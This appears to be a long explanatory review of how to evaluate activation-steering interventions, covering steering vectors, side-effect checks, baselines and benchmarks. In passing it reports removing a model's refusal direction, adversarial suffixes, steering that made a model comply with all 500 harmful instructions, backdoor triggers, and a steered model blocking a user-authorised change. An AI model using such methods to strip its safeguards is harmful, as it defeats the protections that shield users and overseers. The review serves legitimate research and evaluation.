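# Choosing metrics for evaluating alignment interventions based on activation editing

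## What activation steering changes and what an evaluation has to measure

Activation editing techniques change how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes internally while it runs, leaving its trained weights unchanged. Researchers have used them to make models more truthful, less biased or less likely to flatter, and also to break their refusal of harmful requests. The most common form, activation steering, adds a vector to the model's internal state as it processes and generates text. Steering takes little compute because it needs no retraining, and a single number sets the size of the change. It requires access to the model's internals, so academic studies mostly use models with public weights, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

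A steered model that flatters less may also answer factual questions less accurately, write worse or contradict people who are right. Researchers can find only the changes they measure.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer performs two computations. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they received. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does this:

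h ← h + Attention(h), then h ← h + FeedForward(h)

The running total h is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. The later layers all read from the same total, so an edit at a middle layer can affect everything the model computes afterwards.

### Building a steering vector and adding it

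An early recipe, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), subtracted the activation for one prompt from the activation for its opposite, "hate" from "love" for instance. A single pair brings a good deal of accident with it, and Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question. One ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour, the other with the letter of the answer that did not, so whatever the two had in common cancelled out in the subtraction. This construction, the difference of means, remains standard, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) defines it in the same way:

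v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

While the model runs, the experimenter adds the steering vector v at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less. Many studies divide v by its length so that α alone sets the size of the added vector.

Two dimensions are enough to do the arithmetic by hand. Suppose the activations average (3, 1) over sycophantic answers, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, and (1, 1) over honest ones. The difference is (2, 0). Its length is 2, so the unit direction is (1, 0). On a new prompt the model reaches the activation (0.5, 2), and the experimenter steers with strength −1.5:

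(0.5, 2) − 1.5 × (1, 0) = (−1, 2)

Steering lowered the first coordinate by 1.5 and left the second unchanged. The first coordinate was already below the honest average of 1 before steering, and it is now two units below. The equation doesn't account for where an activation starts, which is one reason strong steering can push a model into states it never reaches on its own.

Another operation removes the component along the direction. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares five steering methods, gives the formula as h′ = h − (h · d)d, where d is the unit direction and h · d is the amount of it in h. In the example, (0.5, 2) becomes (0, 2), and (3, 1) would become (0, 1). This edit has no strength setting, and it changes activations more when they contain more of the component. A variant then adds back the average level found in the examples without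 the behaviour, which gives (1, 2). Three edits meant to reduce sycophancy therefore change the first coordinate of the same activation from 0.5 to −1, 0 and 1, so the last one raises it. The method that *ORBIT* (2026) extends to several behaviours at once instead rotates the activation towards or away from the direction and keeps its length fixed.

### Why one direction carries several behaviours

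In the worked example, the first coordinate represents only sycophancy. Real models, however, represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap (superposition). *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that a direction computed from a limited set of examples also picks up any incidental differences between the two halves of the set.

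Suppose the model represents ordinary agreement along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The original activation's component along this direction is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.9. After steering, it is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.0. The experimenter meant to change only sycophancy, but steering also removed nearly half of the agreement signal.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of overlap in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They compared the direction for agreeing with a user's false claim (such as 18 − 12 = 5) with the direction for agreeing with a true one. The cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle) fell from about 0.99 in early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25. Steering with the separate vectors could change one kind of agreement with little effect on the other.

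*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The steering vector, added at layer 8, was the mean activation for disagreement minus the mean for agreement. It cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had sided with the user whichever opinion the user held, but it also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The choice of examples probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated true from false agreement when they built their vectors, whereas Buchan contrasted all agreement with disagreement, which is closer to the usual practice.

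Side effects of this sort are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards and away from about 50 behaviours each. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric, rated the output on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour shifted roughly 22 to 33 others. The median shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, against about 0.007 for random directions, so arbitrary disturbance does not explain the shifts. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the pattern. Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by using only the unsteered model to estimate how an edit travels through the later layers. For the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, this method got the direction of change right in 68 to 78% of cases, against 50 to 58% for always guessing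 the more common direction. An evaluator can use such a forecast to choose which behaviours to check first, but still has to measure the size of each change on the steered model.

### The choices an evaluator makes

Panickssery and colleagues prompted Llama 2 with the claim that people should eat only dessert at every meal. Adding the sycophancy vector produced a reply that this was a great idea, while subtracting it produced an explanation that desserts are high in sugar and fat. To judge from more than this one example whether subtracting the vector is an improvement, an evaluator has to choose the target behaviour, the primary metric, the side effects to check, the baseline, the steering strength and the summary score. The main schools of thought make these choices differently. One measures a single target behaviour and checks general ability, another scores written answers against a prompting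 baseline, a third tests many safety behaviours at once, and a fourth tests related behaviours under stress.

An evaluation has to define its target behaviour more narrowly than "sycophancy", which can mean adopting a user's opinion, endorsing a false claim or praising poor work. A vector that reduces one of these may not reduce the others. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model adopts the user's opinion. It compares a purpose-built sycophancy vector with vectors made for general roles such as Skeptic and Judge, using philosophical questions in which the user states a view and the model picks one of two answers.

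The primary metric is the score that decides whether the target behaviour changed. Kelkar and colleagues used multiple-choice scoring, which reads the model's probabilities for the answer letters and needs no written reply. Their score is

s = log p(answer matching the user's view) − log p(the other answer)

If the model gives the sycophantic answer a probability of 0.8 and the other answer 0.2, s is about 1.39. If steering moves these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, s falls to about 0.41, but a count of the model's choices would not change because it still prefers the sycophantic answer. Kelkar and colleagues report the changes in both s and the share of sycophantic choices. Because one of their models, Gemma 2 27B, had a 93% bias towards option A, they asked every question twice with the options swapped.

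The alternative is to have the model write text and an LLM judge rate it. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 do this on a scale of 1 to 10. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the judge gives one score out of 100 for sycophancy and another for coherence, meaning whether the text is fluent and answers the question. The coherence score matters because a model that produces gibberish would also score low on sycophancy.

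Side effects fall into two broad groups. Some affect general ability, meaning knowledge, reasoning and instruction following on tasks unrelated to the target. Others affect behaviours close to the target that should stay as they were. For example, a less sycophantic model should still agree with true statements and change its answer when a user produces real evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) examines this capacity to respond to evidence. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), steering against sycophancy left a model reluctant to give a plain yes even on elementary mathematics.

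Kelkar and colleagues did check for this, using eight true and eight false factual claims, and one of their models got all 16 right with the sycophancy vector applied. But the sample is too small to settle much. A model that wrongly rejected one in seven true claims, about the loss Buchan found, would still accept all eight roughly three times in ten.

Four ready-made tests turn up again and again in this literature.

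| Test | Content | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | Share of correct answers, or the probability on the correct one |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | Share of cases where the model prefers the true answer to a plausible false one |
| BBQ | Short scenes involving different social groups, some without enough information to answer | Accuracy, or a bias score for how far the answers follow stereotypes |
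| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests, and benign ones for comparison | Attack success rate (share of harmful requests the model answers) and share of benign requests it refuses |

A score on any of them can only be interpreted against a baseline, which should at minimum be the unsteered model's score on the same questions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for every side effect they measure in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. Panickssery and colleagues made it for MMLU and found that subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability on the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.58. They had cut each question down to two options, so guessing would score 0.5 and the model lost more than a third of its margin over guessing, though they judged the effect of steering on MMLU insignificant overall.

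Random vectors are a second baseline. On Qwen 3 32B, Kelkar and colleagues found that random vectors of the same strength as their sycophancy vector lowered s by 1.10 on average, and they accept that part of the apparent success on that model may come from its sensitivity to any perturbation. Reversing the vector's sign is another easy control. In one of Panickssery and colleagues' tests, on Llama 2 13B, subtracting the vector lowered the sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it, which ought to have raised the score, lowered it to 0.60. A third baseline is prompting the model not to flatter, and if that works as well, the case for editing activations is weaker.

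A steering strength that suits one model does not carry over to another. Kelkar and colleagues used −2000 on Gemma and −200 on Qwen, whose activations are smaller. They chose these values on half of the questions and tested mostly on held-out ones, because tuning the strength on the test questions would make the method look better than it is. Too much strength ruins the text. At 500, one of the role vectors made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth".

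Two measures help catch such damage early. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text; a value of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports the ratio of the steered model's perplexity to the unsteered model's. KL divergence measures how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities, and is zero when they don't change. If steering changed the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 70% and 30%, the divergence would be a little under 0.09. Siu and colleagues discard any setting whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeds 0.1.

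The last choice is whether to combine the results into a single score. When Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the sycophancy vector, MMLU scores fell and TruthfulQA scores rose slightly. Yang and colleagues average the deteriorations across eleven measures, so a gain on one test offsets a loss on another. Siu and colleagues' entanglement score squares each change, averages the squares and takes the square root, so gains and losses both count as side effects. A model that lost five points on one of two tests and gained five on the other would score zero by the first method and five points by the second.

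## The case for one target behaviour and a check on general ability

In most of the first activation-editing studies, from 2023 and 2024, researchers picked a behaviour, measured it with a single score, and ran one or two further tests to see whether the model could still write fluently or answer exam questions. They wanted to know whether a direction inside the model controls a given behaviour at all. This was a sensible way to find out, though researchers have since criticised nearly every part of it.

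The clearest example is *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). Li and colleagues suspected that models sometimes represent the right answer internally but write a wrong one. To test this, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true answers from false ones using the model's activations. On LLaMA 7B, the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers. If the activations carry this unused information, shifting them towards the average for true answers (the difference of means) should make the written answers more truthful, and shifting them in a random direction should not. Roughly as predicted, the main score rose from 30.5% to 42.3% with the difference of means and only to 31.2% with a random direction, even at the best strength Li and colleagues found for it.

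A prediction this specific needs only one score. Ratings of sixty other behaviours would not test it and would add false positives. Ong and colleagues rated 67 behaviours, and at the usual 5% significance threshold, about three of them would appear to change by chance alone. Naming the score in advance also makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

The plan also takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues computed each steering vector in under five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two, and they tested each behaviour on 50 held-out questions. Anyone with similar hardware can repeat the experiment and should get nearly the same numbers.

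Published materials also help readers notice when a behaviour's label is misleading. One of the seven behaviours in that study is "survival instinct", but the printed rubric gives a 10 to an answer that *accepts* being switched off. A reader who saw only the chart label would interpret the result backwards.

### How the available datasets set the targets

A difference of means needs many contrasting examples, so behaviours that already had a suitable dataset came first.

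Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA as their dataset for truthfulness. It has 817 questions, each with several true and several false answers, which they rearranged into 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. They could use some of the questions to find the direction and the rest to test it. They noted that the dataset covers only one aspect of truth, avoiding common human misconceptions.

Panickssery and colleagues took most of their targets from a collection of two-option questions that Anthropic released in 2022. These covered corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward and coordination with other AI systems. One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The sycophancy questions came from the same collection and define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's views on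 politics or language-processing research. The team had GPT-4 write new questions for hallucination and refusal.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* drew on controlled text generation, an older field that already had standard prompts and published scores for competing methods. It targeted toxicity and the sentiment of film reviews, and included a demonstration in which the model talked about weddings.

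*Representation Engineering* (2023) covers the widest range of behaviours. The researchers again measured honesty with TruthfulQA. For bias, they built the vector from StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements. For power-seeking, they used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that tracks how much power a player gains and how immorally the player acts.

Refusal, the target behaviour in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), is convenient to measure because stock phrases reveal it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) trace two common scores to that paper and other early work. One is the share of harmful requests that the model answers without a phrase such as "I am sorry". The other is a harmfulness rating from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

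The "alignment-relevant" behaviours in this literature were chosen partly because other people had already collected data on them. This is not an objection to any single experiment, but nobody chose the behaviours as a representative sample, so a success rate across them is weak evidence about other behaviours.

### What the primary scores rewarded

The choice of dataset mostly determined the choice of score. Panickssery and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter that matched the behaviour, and had GPT-4 rate written answers as a second measure. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* used automatic classifiers to score toxicity and sentiment. *Representation Engineering* measured honesty by accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 54.0% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with a method that needs more than three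 times the usual computation.

Li and colleagues had to deal with a loophole. A model can score perfectly on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Their main metric therefore multiplies two shares:

score = (share of answers that are true) × (share of answers that are informative)

Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged the answers. In a blind comparison with human ratings, they slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. Li and colleagues saw no sign that the judges favoured any method.

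The results for Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, show why the second factor matters. Steering raised the share of true answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose less, from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers gives an informative share of about 93% before steering and 84% after, so some of the gain in truthfulness came with less informative answers. When Li and colleagues gradually increased the steering strength on LLaMA 7B, the combined score rose and then fell.

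This is a good side-effect check, built into the primary metric. It works because the researchers could identify in advance the easiest way to game that metric.

### What the checks on general ability found

The most sensitive early check measured how well the steered model still predicted ordinary web text. Li and colleagues reported cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, and KL divergence. On Vicuna, cross-entropy rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so perplexity roughly doubled. KL divergence was 0.40 on LLaMA 7B, 0.61 on Alpaca (another LLaMA derivative) and 1.41 on Vicuna. All three KL values are far above Siu and colleagues' limit of 0.1, but the comparison is loose because that limit applies to instructions, not web text.

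By contrast, the same intervention raised LLaMA 7B's score on MMLU's exam questions from 35.7% to 40.2%, so an evaluator who had run only that test would have reported an improvement with no drawback. The intervention also brought small gains on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Li and colleagues suggest that MMLU gained most because its format resembles TruthfulQA's. The MMLU score also had little room to fall, since the unsteered model was only about eleven points above the 25% expected from guessing.

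Panickssery and colleagues also used MMLU, in a version with two answer options per question. The model's average probability for the correct answer was 0.63 without steering, and stayed between 0.57 and 0.65 when they added or subtracted the vector for each of seven behaviours. The largest drop came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which was meant to make the model more accurate.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* tested the wedding vector's effect on general knowledge with nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank facts and found it negligible. But it checked the vectors for toxicity and sentiment, the targets with practical value, only for fluency and relevance, and both clearly declined. With steering, Llama 3 continued 67% of negative film reviews in a positive tone, up from 42%. The perplexity of those continuations, as scored by a GPT-3 model, rose from 6.1 to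 15.2, and their similarity to the prompt fell by about a third.

The refusal study ran a larger set of tests, comparing each original model with a version from which the researchers had removed the refusal direction. These are its results for the four Qwen models, in percentage points:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −4.6 |
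| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | −6.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 14B | +0.2 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* fairly describes the effect as very small except on TruthfulQA, and names Qwen 7B and Yi 34B as the main exceptions. Of the three tests, TruthfulQA is the closest to an alignment property and the only one on which every Qwen model got worse. If MMLU had been the only test, the edit would have looked nearly harmless on three of these four models.

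*Representation Engineering* fitted the check to the target more closely than the other studies did:

| Target | Primary result | Check | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less power-seeking in text games | Power score 105.4 → 99.9 | Reward earned in the games | 17.7 → 18.8 |
| Refusing harmful requests that carry an adversarial suffix | 16% → 83% refused | Benign requests followed | 98% → 92% |
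| Reciting fewer memorised quotations | 89% → 38–48% recited exactly | Dates of historical events | 97.2% → 96.2% |

The power-seeking result strictly belongs to fine-tuning, since the researchers trained small add-on weights to reproduce the shifted activations. The memorisation test has the best design of the three. A model that no longer recites quotations might simply have lost its knowledge, and the dates show that it mostly had not. (An adversarial suffix, in the second row, is a string of near-nonsense that makes a model drop its refusal.)

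### What the early checks left out

Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve papers on steering and recorded which side effects each had checked. Eight checked general ability, five of them by looking only at coherence and three by measuring performance on benchmarks. One paper fully checked a related behaviour by testing whether a model steered away from over-refusal still refused harmful requests. *Representation Engineering* got partial credit for a similar check. None of the twelve tested whether a related behaviour survived changed conditions, such as prompts designed to break a model's refusals, and three checked no side effects at all.

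The count slightly understates what these papers tested. The table lists only coherence for Li and colleagues, although they also ran MMLU. It lists no related behaviours for Panickssery and colleagues, although they tested their sycophancy vector on TruthfulQA, reasoning that a flattering model might repeat a user's misconceptions. *Representation Engineering* measured compliance with benign requests under attack in its suffix experiment, which is close to the test that the table marks as missing from every paper. Correcting these entries would change a few cells, but most of the column for related behaviours would stay empty.

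In an experiment reported in *Representation Engineering*, researchers steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model towards different emotions and then gave it 500 harmful instructions. The model complied with none of them when it was unsteered or steered towards sadness, but with all of them when steered towards happiness. A check on general ability using MMLU could not have detected this change, because MMLU contains no harmful requests. The researchers found it because they were looking for a link between mood and compliance, which psychologists had described in people.

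Since then, newer models have replaced GPT-2-XL, OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2 in most steering research, and LLM judges have largely replaced purpose-built classifiers. Researchers also rely less on multiple-choice scores as primary metrics, partly because *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) showed that a corrigibility vector that worked on a two-option question failed without the options. The founding studies are still good evidence that directions in activation space can influence behaviour, but their reassuring results on side effects apply only to the models and vectors they tested.

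### How the choice of target decides the verdict

Panickssery and colleagues' results differ between target behaviours. On Llama 2 13B, adding the corrigibility vector raised the multiple-choice score from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.45. With the same model and method, adding and subtracting the sycophancy vector both lowered the sycophancy score. If the study had covered only one of these behaviours, its conclusion would have depended on which one.

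Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, took this up on a larger scale. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories, using difference-of-means vectors at layer 15. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the intended trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. As a baseline, the same model received a one-line instruction to play the part. The trait scores for four of the categories were:

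| Category | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

An evaluator who tested steering only on extraversion would have concluded that it works as well as prompting, while one who tested it only on Marie Curie would have concluded that it hardly works. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general disposition but cannot supply facts, such as a scientist's biography, that the context has not already activated. They also tested whether the separation between a vector's positive and negative examples predicts success. The correlation was −0.05, so evaluators cannot use this separation to guess which targets will respond.

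Trait scores alone make steering look better than it was, because they don't measure coherence or relevance. Average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, and average relevance was 44.0 under steering and roughly 80 under prompting. These averages cover all trials, including those at strengths that made the text incoherent, so a well-chosen strength would probably do better. Using one layer for all 50 behaviours may also have put some categories at a disadvantage.

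Success in the misalignment category means that the model became *more* deceptive or sycophantic, whereas an alignment intervention has to make the model less so. The two directions may not be equally easy. For example, the corrigibility vector moved its score by 0.26 when added and by 0.12 when subtracted.

The verdict also depends on how narrowly the researcher defines the target. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that states each kind of target at three levels of detail. In one example, Level 1 is to express autonomy, Level 2 is to express it by presenting decisions as one's own, and Level 3 is to do so with the word "self-authored". The benchmark has eight targets at each level in each of three domains: personality, sentiment and language features.

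An LLM judge gives every answer three scores from 0 to 4, for the target concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f). SteerEval combines them with the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The harmonic mean punishes a single weak score. An answer rated 4, 4 and 1 gets 2.0, where the ordinary average would be 3.0. The combined scores for the personality targets on Gemma 2 9B were as follows, with RePS standing for a steering vector that the researchers trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

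| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |
| Written instruction | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |

At Level 1, both kinds of steering slightly beat the instruction. At Level 3, the difference of means does no better than leaving the model alone. Averaged over all domains and levels on this model, the instruction scores 3.10, RePS 2.56 and the difference of means 1.98, so a reader who saw only the overall ranking would not know that steering is competitive on broad targets. Xu and colleagues chose each steering strength with only five validation questions per target and do not claim to have tuned it perfectly. Better tuning might narrow the Level 3 gap between 0.05 and 3.17, but it is unlikely to close it.

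How far this carries over to alignment is uncertain, because SteerEval leaves out safety-critical behaviours. "Be less sycophantic" looks like a Level 1 target, the kind on which steering works best. But the model should still agree when the user is right, which requires it to respond to the facts of each case, and none of SteerEval's three levels tests this.

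## The case for scoring written answers against prompting

Xu and colleagues scored free text and compared every steering vector with a written instruction. A second group of researchers thinks every evaluation should do both. People who use a language model read what it writes, so a score based on multiple-choice answer letters measures something they never see. Anyone who wants different answers can usually ask for them without access to the model's internals, so steering ought to do better than a plain instruction.

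Reading the output also guards against trusting a vector's label. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers for four tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steer for one task but steer for an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so they are weak evidence about ordinary difference-of-means vectors. But they do show that a direction need not have one fixed meaning, and Hewitt advises relying on strong evaluations.

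### Answer letters and written text

Pres and colleagues argue that an evaluation should test open-ended writing, account for the model's confidence in its tokens, allow comparison between behaviours, and include an informative baseline.

The corrigibility example motivates the requirement for open-ended writing. Pres and colleagues told Llama 2 7B Chat never to let its user change it, then added the corrigibility vector at twice its normal size. When they asked the model to authorise a more formal tone and offered the options "yes" and "no", it chose "yes". When they asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization", even though the user was offering that authorization. They show one sampled answer for each format, which establishes that the formats can disagree but not how often they do.

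Confidence matters because a single written answer can hide an effect. In another test, the researchers added a vector for myopia (preferring immediate rewards) and asked whether the model wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The prompt supplied the start of the reply, "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", and the model continued with "latter option". The vector had shifted the next-token probabilities even though the written answer didn't show it. "Immediate" was as likely as "latter", at 0.39 each, and the short-sighted tokens among the top ten had a combined probability of about 0.56. The unsteered model had no short-sighted token in its top ten.

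The other two requirements are simpler. Counting words such as "bride" and "groom" works for a wedding vector, but corrigibility has no such vocabulary, so word counts cannot compare a wedding vector with a corrigibility vector. An evaluator also learns little from a question that the unsteered model already answers in the desired way.

Pres and colleagues' own metric works as follows:

1. Collect questions, each with a continuation that shows the behaviour (positive) and one that shows its opposite (negative). They used 50 open-ended questions per behaviour and had GPT-4 write the continuations.
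2. Compute the log-likelihood of every continuation, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it, first without steering and then with it.
3. Rescale each model's values by the average of its likeliest negative and its least likely positive, which puts different behaviours on a common scale.
4. Select the continuations on which the unsteered model shows the weakest preference for the behaviour: the least likely positives and the likeliest negatives. Do this for 25%, 50% and 75% of each group.
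5. Average the change in each group separately.

The result is a pair of numbers, and an effective vector makes both of them positive. For the 25% selection, the results were:

| Intervention | Rise in positive continuations | Fall in negative continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' truthfulness method | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Subtracting the hallucination vector | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Adding the corrigibility vector | −0.01 | 0.04 |
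| Adding the myopia vector | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The myopia vector made short-sighted answers less likely, but it reduced the likelihood of far-sighted answers even more. A score based only on the gap between the two would therefore show a gain of 0.03. Reporting the two changes separately reveals this and lets an evaluator weight them to suit the target. For example, someone trying to reduce toxicity mainly cares about the fall in toxic text.

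The metric only partly meets its designers' first requirement, because the steered model doesn't write anything. It only assigns probabilities to sentences written by GPT-4, which Pres and colleagues acknowledge may be unlike anything Llama 2 would produce. They also use the unsteered model as their baseline, so their results can't be used to tell whether prompting the model with an instruction would have worked better.

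Later work suggests that the gap between formats can run in either direction, so an evaluator could not correct for it as a constant bias. In the corrigibility example, multiple choice made the vector look stronger than it was. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports the reverse for personality. Positive steering went with lower agreeableness and higher Machiavellianism in answers to open-ended questions, while a multiple-choice personality test showed the same tendency more weakly.

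Checks for damage have the same problem. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. They were trying to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A steering direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models did no better than random directions, and no single setting disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but an ordinary user would not know the trigger. Multiple-choice benchmarks probably miss some of the damage because choosing a letter takes one token, whereas in a long answer every steered token becomes part of the context for the next. The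 small changes in MMLU scores in the founding studies are therefore weak evidence that those models still wrote well.

### Five hundred concepts and three scores

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared activation editing with prompting on a large scale. Its target concepts are automatically generated descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to break a model's activations into many separate features. One example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

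For each concept, every trained method could use the same 144 examples. Half were answers in which GPT-4o-mini had included the concept, and half were ordinary answers from the model under test. At test time, the model received ten everyday instructions per concept and wrote up to 128 tokens for each. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported scores on the other five. For the prompting baseline, they had a language model write an instruction for the concept and placed it before the user's request.

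An LLM judge gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. AxBench combines the three with the harmonic mean, as SteerEval does. An answer rated (2, 2, 1) scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, below its ordinary average of 1.67. An answer rated (2, 0, 2) is fluent and incorporates the concept but ignores the instruction. Its ordinary average is 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0, the value the formula approaches as any one score shrinks towards zero. A method therefore can't make up for ignoring the instruction by mentioning the concept more often.

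These were the main results:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Average of all layers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

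LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only small add-on matrices. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it. They tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts and the smaller model, so its average is not comparable with the others.

Prompting scored highest, and its lead was wider on the larger model. At layer 20, prompting scored 0.34 higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while ReFT-r1 scored only 0.12 higher. Larger models follow instructions better, but that does not automatically make steering with a fixed vector more effective.

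The ranking of fine-tuning above steering depends partly on how the methods are classified. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it learns an edit to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. By the usual definition, the best method after prompting was a form of activation editing. Unlike the difference of means, LoReFT optimises its edit on examples of the desired text.

AxBench also tested how well each direction could detect its concept in a passage, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The two best methods were the difference of means, at 0.942, and a linear probe, at 0.940. Used as steering vectors, they scored 0.239 and 0.098. A direction can therefore be excellent at detecting a concept but poor at producing it, so detection accuracy cannot replace reading the steered text.

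### Steering that imitates a prompt

Besides serving as a baseline, prompting gave researchers an effect to imitate with activation editing. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction changes a model's activations. They took an answer the model had written under an instruction, ran it through the model with and without that instruction in the context, and calculated the difference in activations at each token.

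That change turned out to be large at some tokens and almost absent at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The function λ has its own learned direction w and offset b, and is zero for activations that need no intervention. In the method's most successful version on AxBench, v, w and b were trained at every layer to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones.

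This version scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, against the published prompting scores of 0.731 and 1.075. The separate judge scores, which include the researchers' own rerun of the prompting baseline, show where the gain came from:

| Score | 2B, prompting | 2B, imitation | 9B, prompting | 9B, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.719 | 1.064 | 1.055 | 1.202 |
| Relevance to the instruction | 1.760 | 1.427 | 1.858 | 1.743 |
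| Fluency | 1.072 | 1.042 | 1.132 | 1.096 |
| Combined | 0.720 | 0.871 | 1.054 | 1.120 |

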